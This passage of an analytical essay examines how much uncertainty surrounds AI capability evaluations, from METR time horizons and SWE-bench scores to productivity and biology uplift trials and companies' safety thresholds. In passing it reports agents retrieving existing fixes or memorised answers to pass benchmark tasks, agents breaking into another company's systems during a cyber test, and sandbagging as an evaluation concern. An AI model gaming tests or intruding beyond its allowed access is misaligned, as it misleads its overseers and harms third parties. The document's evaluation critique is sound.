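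*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that we would need an interval scale, on which one more unit always represents the same amount of improvement, to say that general capability itself is growing exponentially. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in horizons, and their model does not use release dates. But their difficulty curve is flat from two to 30 minutes, and the best systems passed through that range between 2023 and early 2025. Some of the fast growth in those years may therefore represent less improvement than the same number of doublings would elsewhere on the curve.

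This objection matters a lot to someone who reads the chart as a measure of intelligence, but less to someone who only wants to know when systems will pass a 100-hour task, since hours of human work are a good unit for that question.

### What this does to forecasts

An error in the level of the horizon usually shifts a forecast by months, while an error in its growth can shift it by years. If every estimated horizon is too high by a factor of k, the true trend reaches any given length log₂ k doublings later than forecast. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error delays the date by only 4.3 months.

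The choice of doubling time has a larger effect. Going from a working week to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 5.6 doublings. Starting in November 2026, that would take about 16 months with a doubling time of 89 days, 20 months with a doubling time of 3.6 months, and three years at the pace since 2019.

The shape of the curve matters most for forecasts further ahead. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, a parameter called the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor" sets how far future growth departs from an exponential. Kwa points out in the note for METR that there is little data on this parameter, and that changing it can move the predicted arrival of the first "Automated Coder", an AI able to take over an AI company's coding, between 2028 and 2050.

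A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes g times as long as the one before:

| g | Time for 3 doublings | Time for 12 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.8 months | 26 months |
| 1.0 | 10.8 months | 43 months |
| 1.1 | 11.9 months | 77 months |

After three doublings, the three cases are about a month apart. A twofold error in one horizon is equivalent to 3.6 months of growth, so a forecaster could not tell which case is true from almost a year of new results. By the twelfth doubling, the cases are more than four years apart. With g = 0.9, the horizon would become infinite after 36 months.

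Kwa accepts that there is a good argument for an infinite horizon, since an AI that can do everything people can do would have no task length at which it starts to fail. Cotra gives a reason why this might happen fairly early. Few projects are year-long tasks in the way that fixing a simple bug is an hour-long task. Most consist of pieces that take a few weeks each, so agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might be able to divide up and finish much larger projects. She doubts that this will work completely, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

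### Cotra's forecast

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast how long the longest 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, but she set her median higher, at 24 hours, because growth might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th was about 40.

Five weeks later, METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6. By 5 March, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and her new guess for their 50% time horizon was over 100 hours. She knew the estimate's interval was wide, but Opus 4.6 had solved most of the suite's longest software tasks at least once. Other agents had written a C compiler and moved a large game to a new platform, projects that would take a person weeks or months.

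The interval alone cast doubt on her January median. The table projects METR's estimate and both ends of its interval forward ten months, at a fast and a slow rate of growth.

| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | After ten months, doubling every 3.6 months | After ten months, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 36 hours | 14 hours |
| 12 hours | 82 hours | 32 hours |
| 66 hours | 453 hours | 178 hours |

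Only one of the six combinations gives less than 24 hours, and it needs both the lowest horizon and the slower pace.

The estimate reported for GPT-6 Astra, about 40 hours, is well above the January median and level with the 80th percentile, so Cotra was right to raise her forecast. The new guess may have been too high, though, since 40 hours is 0.7 doublings above the old median and 1.3 doublings below 100 hours. The estimate does not settle which forecast was closer, because December is not over, a newer system may score higher, and the estimate comes from a different suite and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

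The range for the Opus 4.6 result was wide, at 5 to 66 hours, but even its lower end was about equal to the previous record. A forecaster who dismissed the result as too noisy and kept the 24-hour median would have ignored that evidence. A wide interval is a reason to move a forecast less far than the headline number suggests, but in this case the forecast still should have moved.

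## Are other headline results more precise?

Scores on ordinary benchmarks have much narrower intervals than METR's time horizons. If a system passes 80% of 500 independent tasks, the 95% interval runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%. But the best models are often only a few points apart, so an interval this wide can leave their order in doubt. Similarly, in trials that compare people working with and without AI, even a seemingly narrow interval can include both a benefit and a harm.

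### Small leads between models

According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score on that benchmark rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. That 6-point gain is no more than the largest gap Bjarnason and colleagues found between identical runs of one agent, so the difference between a lucky run and an unlucky one can look like half a year of progress.

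Several of their agents had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between runs. If two equally good agents like these run once each, their scores will differ by up to 4.2 points in 95% of cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real lead, an evaluator needs roughly this many runs of each agent:

runs = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ d²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and d is the lead in points. With σ = 1.5, detecting a three-point lead takes about four runs per agent, and detecting a one-point lead takes about 35. Bjarnason and colleagues point out that most papers report a single run.

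The score also depends on what counts as success when an agent gets several attempts. One of the tested agents, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% on all five. A developer who can check the results and try again might care about the 52.9% figure, while someone who needs the same job done correctly every night should look at the 15.5% figure.

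Running a test more times does not correct for differences between the computers used to test two models. Anthropic found that 5.8% of attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0 crashed for technical reasons under strict limits on computing resources, compared with 0.5% without limits. The effect can be smaller on other benchmarks. Five times the memory raised scores by only 1.5 points on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each.

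These effects don't necessarily cancel out when two models use the same set-up. In one Terminal-Bench task, some models first install a large collection of standard data-science software, which uses up the memory if the limit is strict. Others write the necessary mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. A strict limit favours the second group and a generous one favours the first, so the evaluator's choice of limit can affect the ranking. Anthropic recommends doubting any lead of less than three points until the developers have published their set-ups and matched them.

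Even the number of tasks can differ between two scores on the same benchmark. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of technical difficulties. A model that solved 334 of those 477 would score 70%, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on the missing 23. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch's own tests use 484 problems, and it substantially upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so its scores from before and after the upgrade are not directly comparable either.

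Some leads are larger than the measurement uncertainty. On a leaderboard for building interactive 3D scenes, Claude Fable 5.2 had a rating of 1,271 in November 2026, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 1,204 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 1,202, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo*. An Elo rating summarises the results of head-to-head comparisons. On the usual scale, a 67-point lead means winning about 60% of them, and a two-point lead means winning 50.3%. Fable's interval, 1,246 to 1,297, lies entirely above Sonnet's, 1,176 to 1,232, so its lead is probably real on tasks like these, although the leaderboard has only 55 of them. Sonnet's two-point lead over Opus is almost no evidence that it is better.

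### Broken and leaked tasks

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 because of two problems unrelated to chance: many of the remaining tasks were faulty, and the models had seen some of the solutions in training.

OpenAI had at least six experienced software engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, most often automatic tests that required details the task never mentioned. For example, one problem asks for a change to a program that draws diagrams of code, but its tests reject even a correct solution if it doesn't include a function named "get_annotation".

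That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the leading model in February was within three points of that. Two models near the limit could score almost the same despite having very different abilities.

Some models can still pass faulty tasks because they have memorised the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the whole field's progress in six months. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included details from the release notes of the software it was fixing. OpenAI also got models from three companies, including its own, to reproduce task descriptions or solutions from memory. The faults lower scores and the memorised answers raise them, by amounts that vary from model to model, so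 the two errors may not cancel out.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. Its public part has 731 tasks, nearly 50% more than SWE-bench Verified, which should reduce sampling error. But OpenAI later audited this benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that researchers working with AI agents counted 200 broken tasks and human engineers counted 249. Both benchmarks take their tasks from the history of real software projects, where the tests often check for one particular fix and the discussion explaining it is elsewhere. Taking more tasks from such projects reproduces the problem.

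The best models passed 80.3% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, which would be impossible if 30% of them had no passable solution. This is partly because some of the broken tasks are too easy, with tests that also accept incomplete work. Agents may also be looking up the answers. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, found that in 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's successful SWE-bench Pro solutions, the agent had retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out. When Cursor hid the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

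The 63% figure makes the problem look worse than it was for Opus. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of its original score, but the score dropped by only 14, so Opus could apparently solve most of those tasks without help. The comparison between the two models still changed a great deal, with Opus's lead growing from 12 points in the open set-up to 19 in the restricted one.

The table compares these effects with half a year of progress on SWE-bench Verified.

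| Cause of the difference | Benchmark | Size in points | Would more runs or tasks reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress of the best models in six months | SWE-bench Verified | 6.0 | – |
| Chance (best against worst of ten runs) | SWE-bench Verified | 2.2 to 6.0 | Yes |
| Five times the memory | SWE-bench | 1.5 | No |
| Unlimited instead of strict resources | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 6 | No |
| "Almost impossible" tasks that GPT-5.2 solved | SWE-bench Verified | 6.2 | No |
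| Blocking access to existing fixes | SWE-bench Pro | 14 and 21 | No |

Systematic error is usually the bigger concern for benchmark scores. Fixing it requires reading the tasks and the agents' work. OpenAI did this only after companies had been quoting the scores for well over a year.

### Developers with and without AI

METR's productivity trials measure how AI affects the people who use it. Experienced open-source developers list tasks they intend to do on their own projects. METR randomly decides whether they may use AI for each task, and the developers record how long it takes. Because the assignment is random, the tasks that allow AI should, on average, be as hard as the rest.

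In the first trial, from early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. Many people had expected AI to save time, and the 19% figure became widely known, but the 95% interval ran from 2% to 39%. A 2% slowdown would be hard for a developer to notice, while a 39% slowdown would add more than three hours to an eight-hour job.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, who submitted more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explain why they don't trust them. In the table, a negative number means work was faster with AI.

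| Trial and group | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither new estimate is statistically significant, because both intervals include zero. But chance would not easily explain the change between the trials. Tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it in the first trial, and 0.82 times as long for the returning developers in the second, so the second figure is 0.69 times the first. If the trials were independent, the 95% interval for this ratio would be roughly 0.50 to 0.95. That range excludes 1, the value for no change, even though the two intervals in the table overlap.

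The calculation is rough, because the first figure covers everyone in the original trial and the second covers only the ten who came back. A bigger problem is that the second trial left out some developers and tasks. More and more developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, even for pay, and some refused to take part for that reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they withheld some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that might take AI two hours and a person 20 hours.

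Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on most tasks but 40% on the three in ten that developers withhold from a trial. If all the tasks take equally long, the average saving is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 40%, or 15.5%. A trial that excludes the withheld tasks will find 5%. With four times as many developers, the interval would be half as wide but still centred on 5%, and a reader might reasonably rule out a saving of 15%.

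*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looks for this pattern in the tasks that developers submitted. The overall speed-up was 6%, but it was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers therefore seem to have some idea of where AI helps, which supports METR's view that the missing tasks make the estimate too low. The difference is modest, though, and nobody knows whether it would be larger for the tasks developers didn't submit.

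Some developers also worked on other tasks while an agent was running, and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Others wrote better tests or more documentation in one condition than in the other. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR considers these problems less severe than the selection of developers and tasks, but adding participants wouldn't solve them either.

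METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but describes its data as "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. It also calls its estimates a likely lower bound. The missing tasks make that reasonable, but chance could still have made the estimates too favourable to AI. For the tasks that developers submitted, the intervals include slowdowns of up to 9%. METR bases its view that things have improved partly on interviews with developers, and its first study showed that developers can be quite wrong about their own speed.

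### One task for everyone

One way to stop developers from withholding tasks is to give them all the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing AI model further training). METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, so nobody had to work without AI.

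Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This figure does not contradict the 4% and 18% from the earlier trial, because it compares two AI systems rather than AI with no AI. Fable 5's speed-up over no AI would be larger than 1.8-fold if Opus 4.6 already made people faster at this task, and smaller if it slowed them down.

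People differ so much in speed that a trial like this needs more participants than one might expect. Barry's analysis of METR's human times implies that two skilled people often differ by a factor of two or more on the same task. If the spread were similar here, a trial with ten people per model would have an interval of roughly 0.9 to 3.6 around an estimated speed-up of 1.8. The trial would need about 14 people per model for the interval to exclude 1, which means no speed-up.

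Recruiting more people would narrow the interval for this script, but it wouldn't show whether Fable 5 is also 1.8 times as fast at other research. AI agents are unusually well suited to making a program run faster, because they can measure the result after every change and try again. They get no such feedback when deciding which experiment to run. The earlier trial covered hundreds of real tasks but had no control over which ones developers submitted. METR presents the new study as a pilot of the method, and its 1.8 figure should not be treated as a general estimate of how much faster AI research has become.

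### Novices in the laboratory

AI companies and governments worry that AI could help people without training produce dangerous viruses. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026) by a co-author of the trial described below. It was unclear whether this ability would help a beginner in an actual laboratory.

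In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the largest and longest trial of this question. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks similar to the steps for making a virus. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

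The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The upper end is 11 times the lower end, so this interval is nearly as wide, relative to its estimate, as METR's for Opus 4.6.

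With so few successes, the estimate depends on a handful of people. If two more participants with AI had finished, the risk ratio would have been 1.18, and the headline would have been that AI slightly helped.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

The trial's P value for the main measure was 0.759. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time, so the result is no evidence that AI helped. Because a trial of this size could easily miss a real effect, the result is also only weak evidence that AI did not help.

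Power is the chance that a trial will give a significant result when an effect of a given size exists. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The tasks turned out to be much harder, and fewer successes mean less information. At the success rates they observed, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) and 73% power to detect a tripling. If AI had doubled the odds, roughly two out of three such trials would have produced no significant result.

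Arguing that an effect is too small to matter requires stating how large an effect would matter and then checking whether the interval excludes it. Here the answer depends on whether the effect is measured as a ratio or a difference. Before the trial, biology experts and forecasters predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, a ratio of 2.25 and a difference of 15 points. The ratio is inside the interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial doesn't rule it out. The observed difference was −1.4 points, with a 95% interval of about −10 to +7 by a standard method for small counts. A gain of 15 points is well outside that range.

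The trial is therefore more informative than its P value suggests. It gives good reason to reject the forecast that mid-2025 models would enable an extra 15 in every 100 novices to complete the work. It does not rule out an extra five in 100, which could still matter a lot if many people tried.

Other results from the trial point to a modest benefit. On growing cells, where successes were common, 68.8% of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without it. The P value was 0.059, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, it was 0.025. The risk ratios were almost the same, at 1.25 and 1.28, so reporting the first result as "no effect" and the second as "an effect" would greatly exaggerate the difference between them.

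The researchers also fitted a Bayesian model that combined all five laboratory tasks and allowed for differences between participants. It estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least a little. Combining tasks adds information because it uses many more successes than the nine on the main measure, but it assumes that AI's effects on the different tasks are related. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the one they registered in advance.

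Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the results as a positive trend that falls short of significance. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it appears because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones, so a few people who got a good start with AI could put their group ahead on many consecutive steps.

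Sampling error is the main problem with the result for all three core tasks, and a larger trial would reduce it. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%. According to the METR post, the original cost $1.9 million, and skilled staff are a bigger obstacle than money. Four people worked on the trial full time for more than a year.

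A larger trial would still have tested the models of mid-2025. Companies released four new leading models while this trial was running, and the results came out six months after it ended. The models might also have helped more if people had used them better. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a photograph, although the models could have used one to look for mistakes. But people who used AI more did not do better, so it is unclear how much extra training for participants would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

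The choice of task may matter even more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology problems that they could solve at a computer. Those with AI did clearly better than those with only the internet, and on some problems better than experts. This is consistent with the laboratory trial, because a novice can know what to do and still fail to keep cells alive for several weeks. A regulator who saw only the computer-based results would probably overestimate what novices could do in a laboratory, while one who saw only the laboratory trial's 5.2% and 6.6% might conclude that AI gives novices no help.

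## Which important decisions rest on these numbers?

Decision-makers rely on capability evaluations to different degrees. At one extreme, they follow a written rule that specifies what happens when a system reaches a given score. More often, they weigh the result alongside other evidence. Journalists, politicians and forecasters also cite the numbers in public debate, where no formal decision depends on them.

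Measurement error affects decisions most directly when a written rule sets a numerical threshold, because a small error can move a result across it. But such rules are rare. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have only a few numerical thresholds, and none is a benchmark score or a time horizon. The companies make most of their formal decisions by judgment, and METR's time-horizon chart has most visibly influenced public debate.

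### Thresholds in the companies' frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) list capability thresholds, the levels of ability that are supposed to trigger safeguards.

Most of the thresholds are defined only in words. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful" help in creating a known threat. A study like Active Site's laboratory trial can estimate how many more novices succeed with AI, but OpenAI doesn't specify how many more would be meaningful, so the company would still have to decide that even if the estimate were perfectly precise.

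The numerical thresholds all concern the automation of AI research.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for automated AI research | Models could replace all its research staff at a cost within a factor of five, or AI progress doubles in speed | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | AI progress "substantially accelerating", or models that can do the work of any Google team improving AI at about the same cost |
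| Is it numerical? | Yes | Partly | No |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance function |
| On uncertainty | The threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" | Test results are a lower bound on capability | Assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis" |

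These numbers describe costs and the pace of progress, so a test score alone can't show that a threshold has been crossed. Applying the thresholds still requires measuring capability. OpenAI's threshold is progress five times as fast as in 2024, and its example is a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in four weeks. If its models improved by only 80% of a generation in that time, progress would be four times as fast as in 2024, which is below the threshold. To tell the two cases apart, OpenAI would need a scale on which it could measure an improvement to within about 20%, and its framework doesn't name one.

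Test scores affect decisions more directly at an earlier stage. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. If a model scores below them, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the dangerous capability and recommend no further action. A score that is too low because of weak elicitation could therefore end the inquiry. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and regards any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do.

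Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds", which are meant to give a warning before a model reaches a critical capability level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level. If they judge that it is still far away and the risk is acceptable, they may change the alert threshold.

Anthropic's original policy included a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. The company dropped the buffer in October 2024 because it considered the science of evaluations too immature to predict how large it should be. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic also tested models against a benchmark of "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours" (Anthropic, 2026), which resembles a threshold on the time-horizon scale. The current policy includes neither the sixfold buffer nor the 2-8 hour range.

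Even a precise measurement of capability would leave the size of the danger unclear. In a report on its Gemini 3 Pro model, Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data.

All three companies decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for it, or if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has judged to be over the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic wrongly judges a model to be below that threshold, the mistake can therefore also remove the requirement for outside review. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report.

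Critics object to this arrangement at the other two companies too. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes several changes in the latest version but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber capabilities, but none tested it for self-improvement. An independent evaluator would face the same measurement error as the company, but would have less incentive to decide doubtful cases in favour of release.

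### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models.

Companies that sign the chapter must evaluate their models with high scientific and technical rigour. The code breaks this down into internal validity (the result is right for the test as run), external validity (it holds outside the test) and reproducibility. The companies must also try to bring out their models' full ability and guard against sandbagging. METR (2025) links to the code and gives an example framework with separate headings for qualified evaluation teams, adequate resources, suitable tests and rigorous testing.

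The code also requires companies to define measurable levels of risk, based on capabilities, and to add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for improvements after the test, weak elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and safeguards that could fail. These include several systematic errors that a confidence interval leaves out. But the code doesn't set the size of the margin, so two companies with the same test result could reach different decisions and both claim to have followed the code.

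The code sets rules for how to measure and decide, and the companies supply the thresholds. OpenAI's (2026) May document on how its practices fit the code and Californian law kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The AI Act itself does contain a numerical threshold. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer can calculate the number of operations its training used without testing the model.

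### A waiting period for much stronger models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would, among other things, require the leading AI companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If this became law, the rule would depend directly on a comparison between two models, and someone would have to define "much stronger".

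Suppose the law required a wait when a new model's METR time horizon was at least double the older model's. The estimate for Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours) is 2.25 times the one for Opus 4.5 (5 hours 20 minutes), so Anthropic would have had to wait. But Becker thought a single task could have lowered the Opus 4.6 estimate to about eight hours. At that figure, the increase would have been only 1.5 times and the wait would not have applied.

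The law would also have to specify which earlier model each new one is compared with. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of about 1.5 in 60 days. A company that released a model every 60 days would never double the horizon of its previous model, but after three releases its models' horizon would have tripled. Comparing each model with the last one that had to wait would close this loophole.

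Training compute is easier to measure. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy called for new tests after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computation, or after six months of other improvements. Developers can record the amount of computation but have to estimate the contribution of better algorithms. OpenAI notes that advances in reasoning can produce new capabilities with less training than before, so a limit based on raw computation could miss a large improvement.

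Anthropic's current policy leaves a similar comparison to judgment. It requires the company to publish an extra risk analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, but it sets no numerical threshold. That may be workable when the company only has to publish a document. A compulsory delay of two or three months would give companies a strong reason to argue that their new model is only slightly better, and today's evaluations would often be too imprecise to prove them wrong.

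A law could avoid the comparison by imposing the wait on every new leading model. This would also delay minor updates, but that may be better than a dispute over each release.

### OpenAI's precautions with Astra

Uncertainty can be a reason to act. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

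OpenAI had seen the results over the previous few days and had not finished testing. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new security requirements. The framework is stricter for a model that has definitely reached the threshold, requiring OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

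OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the precautions as a two-week pause in one kind of training, a longer delay to the largest planned training run, and monitoring that added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. OpenAI was responding both to uncertainty about Astra and to an incident in which its agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test.

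On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts also set Astra to work on a hardened browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks, including one that took control of a computer when its browser opened a web file.

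The interval around a score on 20 flaws extends up to about 22 percentage points either way. But the attacks on the browser and the operating system are strong evidence whatever the score, because one genuine success proves that a model can do something at least some of the time. A single failure doesn't prove that the model can't do it, since a better scaffold or another attempt might have succeeded. OpenAI still had to decide whether these examples amounted to "many" well-protected systems, so its conclusion was a judgment based on several kinds of evidence.

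In this case, the later evidence supported the precaution. Anthropic took a similar step in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before establishing that the model needed them. In February 2026, Anthropic conceded that showing a model was below its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It judged that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold but still published the kind of sabotage risk report that a model above it would need.

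### Anthropic's staff survey and METR's review

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* rated the risk from automated research and development as "very low". Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was far from being able to automate all the work needed for research in key fields. It based this on AI research, the field it understands best, which it treated as an early indicator for others, such as weapons development.

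Anthropic's tests could do little to rule out a higher level of autonomy in Opus 4.6, because the model had saturated most of them. The Memo's *Special edition* (2026) quotes the company's statement that they "no longer provide useful evidence" for this purpose. Estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

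In May 2026, METR published two versions of an outside assessment of Anthropic's Risk Report. One covers the report as first issued, and the other, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, takes expected corrections into account. In both, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR called a problem "significant" if it created meaningful uncertainty about a claim without overturning the main conclusion.

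| Problem | METR's rating |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer on the key question was "<50% chance" | Significant |
| Employees may misjudge how AI affects their work | Significant |
| Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no" (original version only) | Significant |
| Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | Significant |
| AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it | Significant |
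| Only 16 people took part | Minor |
| Anthropic questioned only those whose answers implied a higher risk | Minor |
| The wording may have encouraged answers that understated the model | Minor |

The answer options are a bigger problem than the small sample. An employee who thought there was a 2% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher and one who thought there was a 45% chance would both have ticked "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Even if all 16 employees had ticked it, or 1,600 had, the survey couldn't have shown whether they thought the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

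Five of the 16 participants did not choose the lowest answer at first. If the 16 were a random sample of similar staff, the 95% interval for the share who would answer as those five did would be about 14% to 56%. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One had never directly answered the question.

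METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. But Anthropic did not question the other 11 in the same way, so nobody would have found out if any of them had misunderstood the threshold in the opposite direction. The follow-up could therefore only lower the apparent risk.

Employees learned from the survey's title and opening statement that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level. One table had questions about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR's own trials with developers also made it doubt that people can judge AI's effect on their work, and especially that they can judge the full potential of a model they have not used for long.

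Even with better survey answers, the argument would have a gap. If AI systems ran all the experiments and people only chose the research direction, Anthropic would be right that its model had not automated everything, but progress could still become much faster and lead to the dangers the company describes.

METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been the only evidence. It agreed, because of evidence from outside the report, that the risk was very low. That evidence included METR's own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any credible account of the model automating a dangerous field after months of public use. The time horizon was therefore part of the background to a formal judgment, but its interval of 5 to 66 hours probably made little difference, because a model that fails half of all 66-hour tasks is far from replacing a research staff. The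 horizon is much less useful for judging whether the model could speed up research while people remain in charge.

METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR wants future agreements to let the company redact only sensitive information. A critical review appeared in this case, but as long as companies can veto publication, the published reviews may not be typical of those evaluators write.

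In its August 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because its best task-based tests had saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026).

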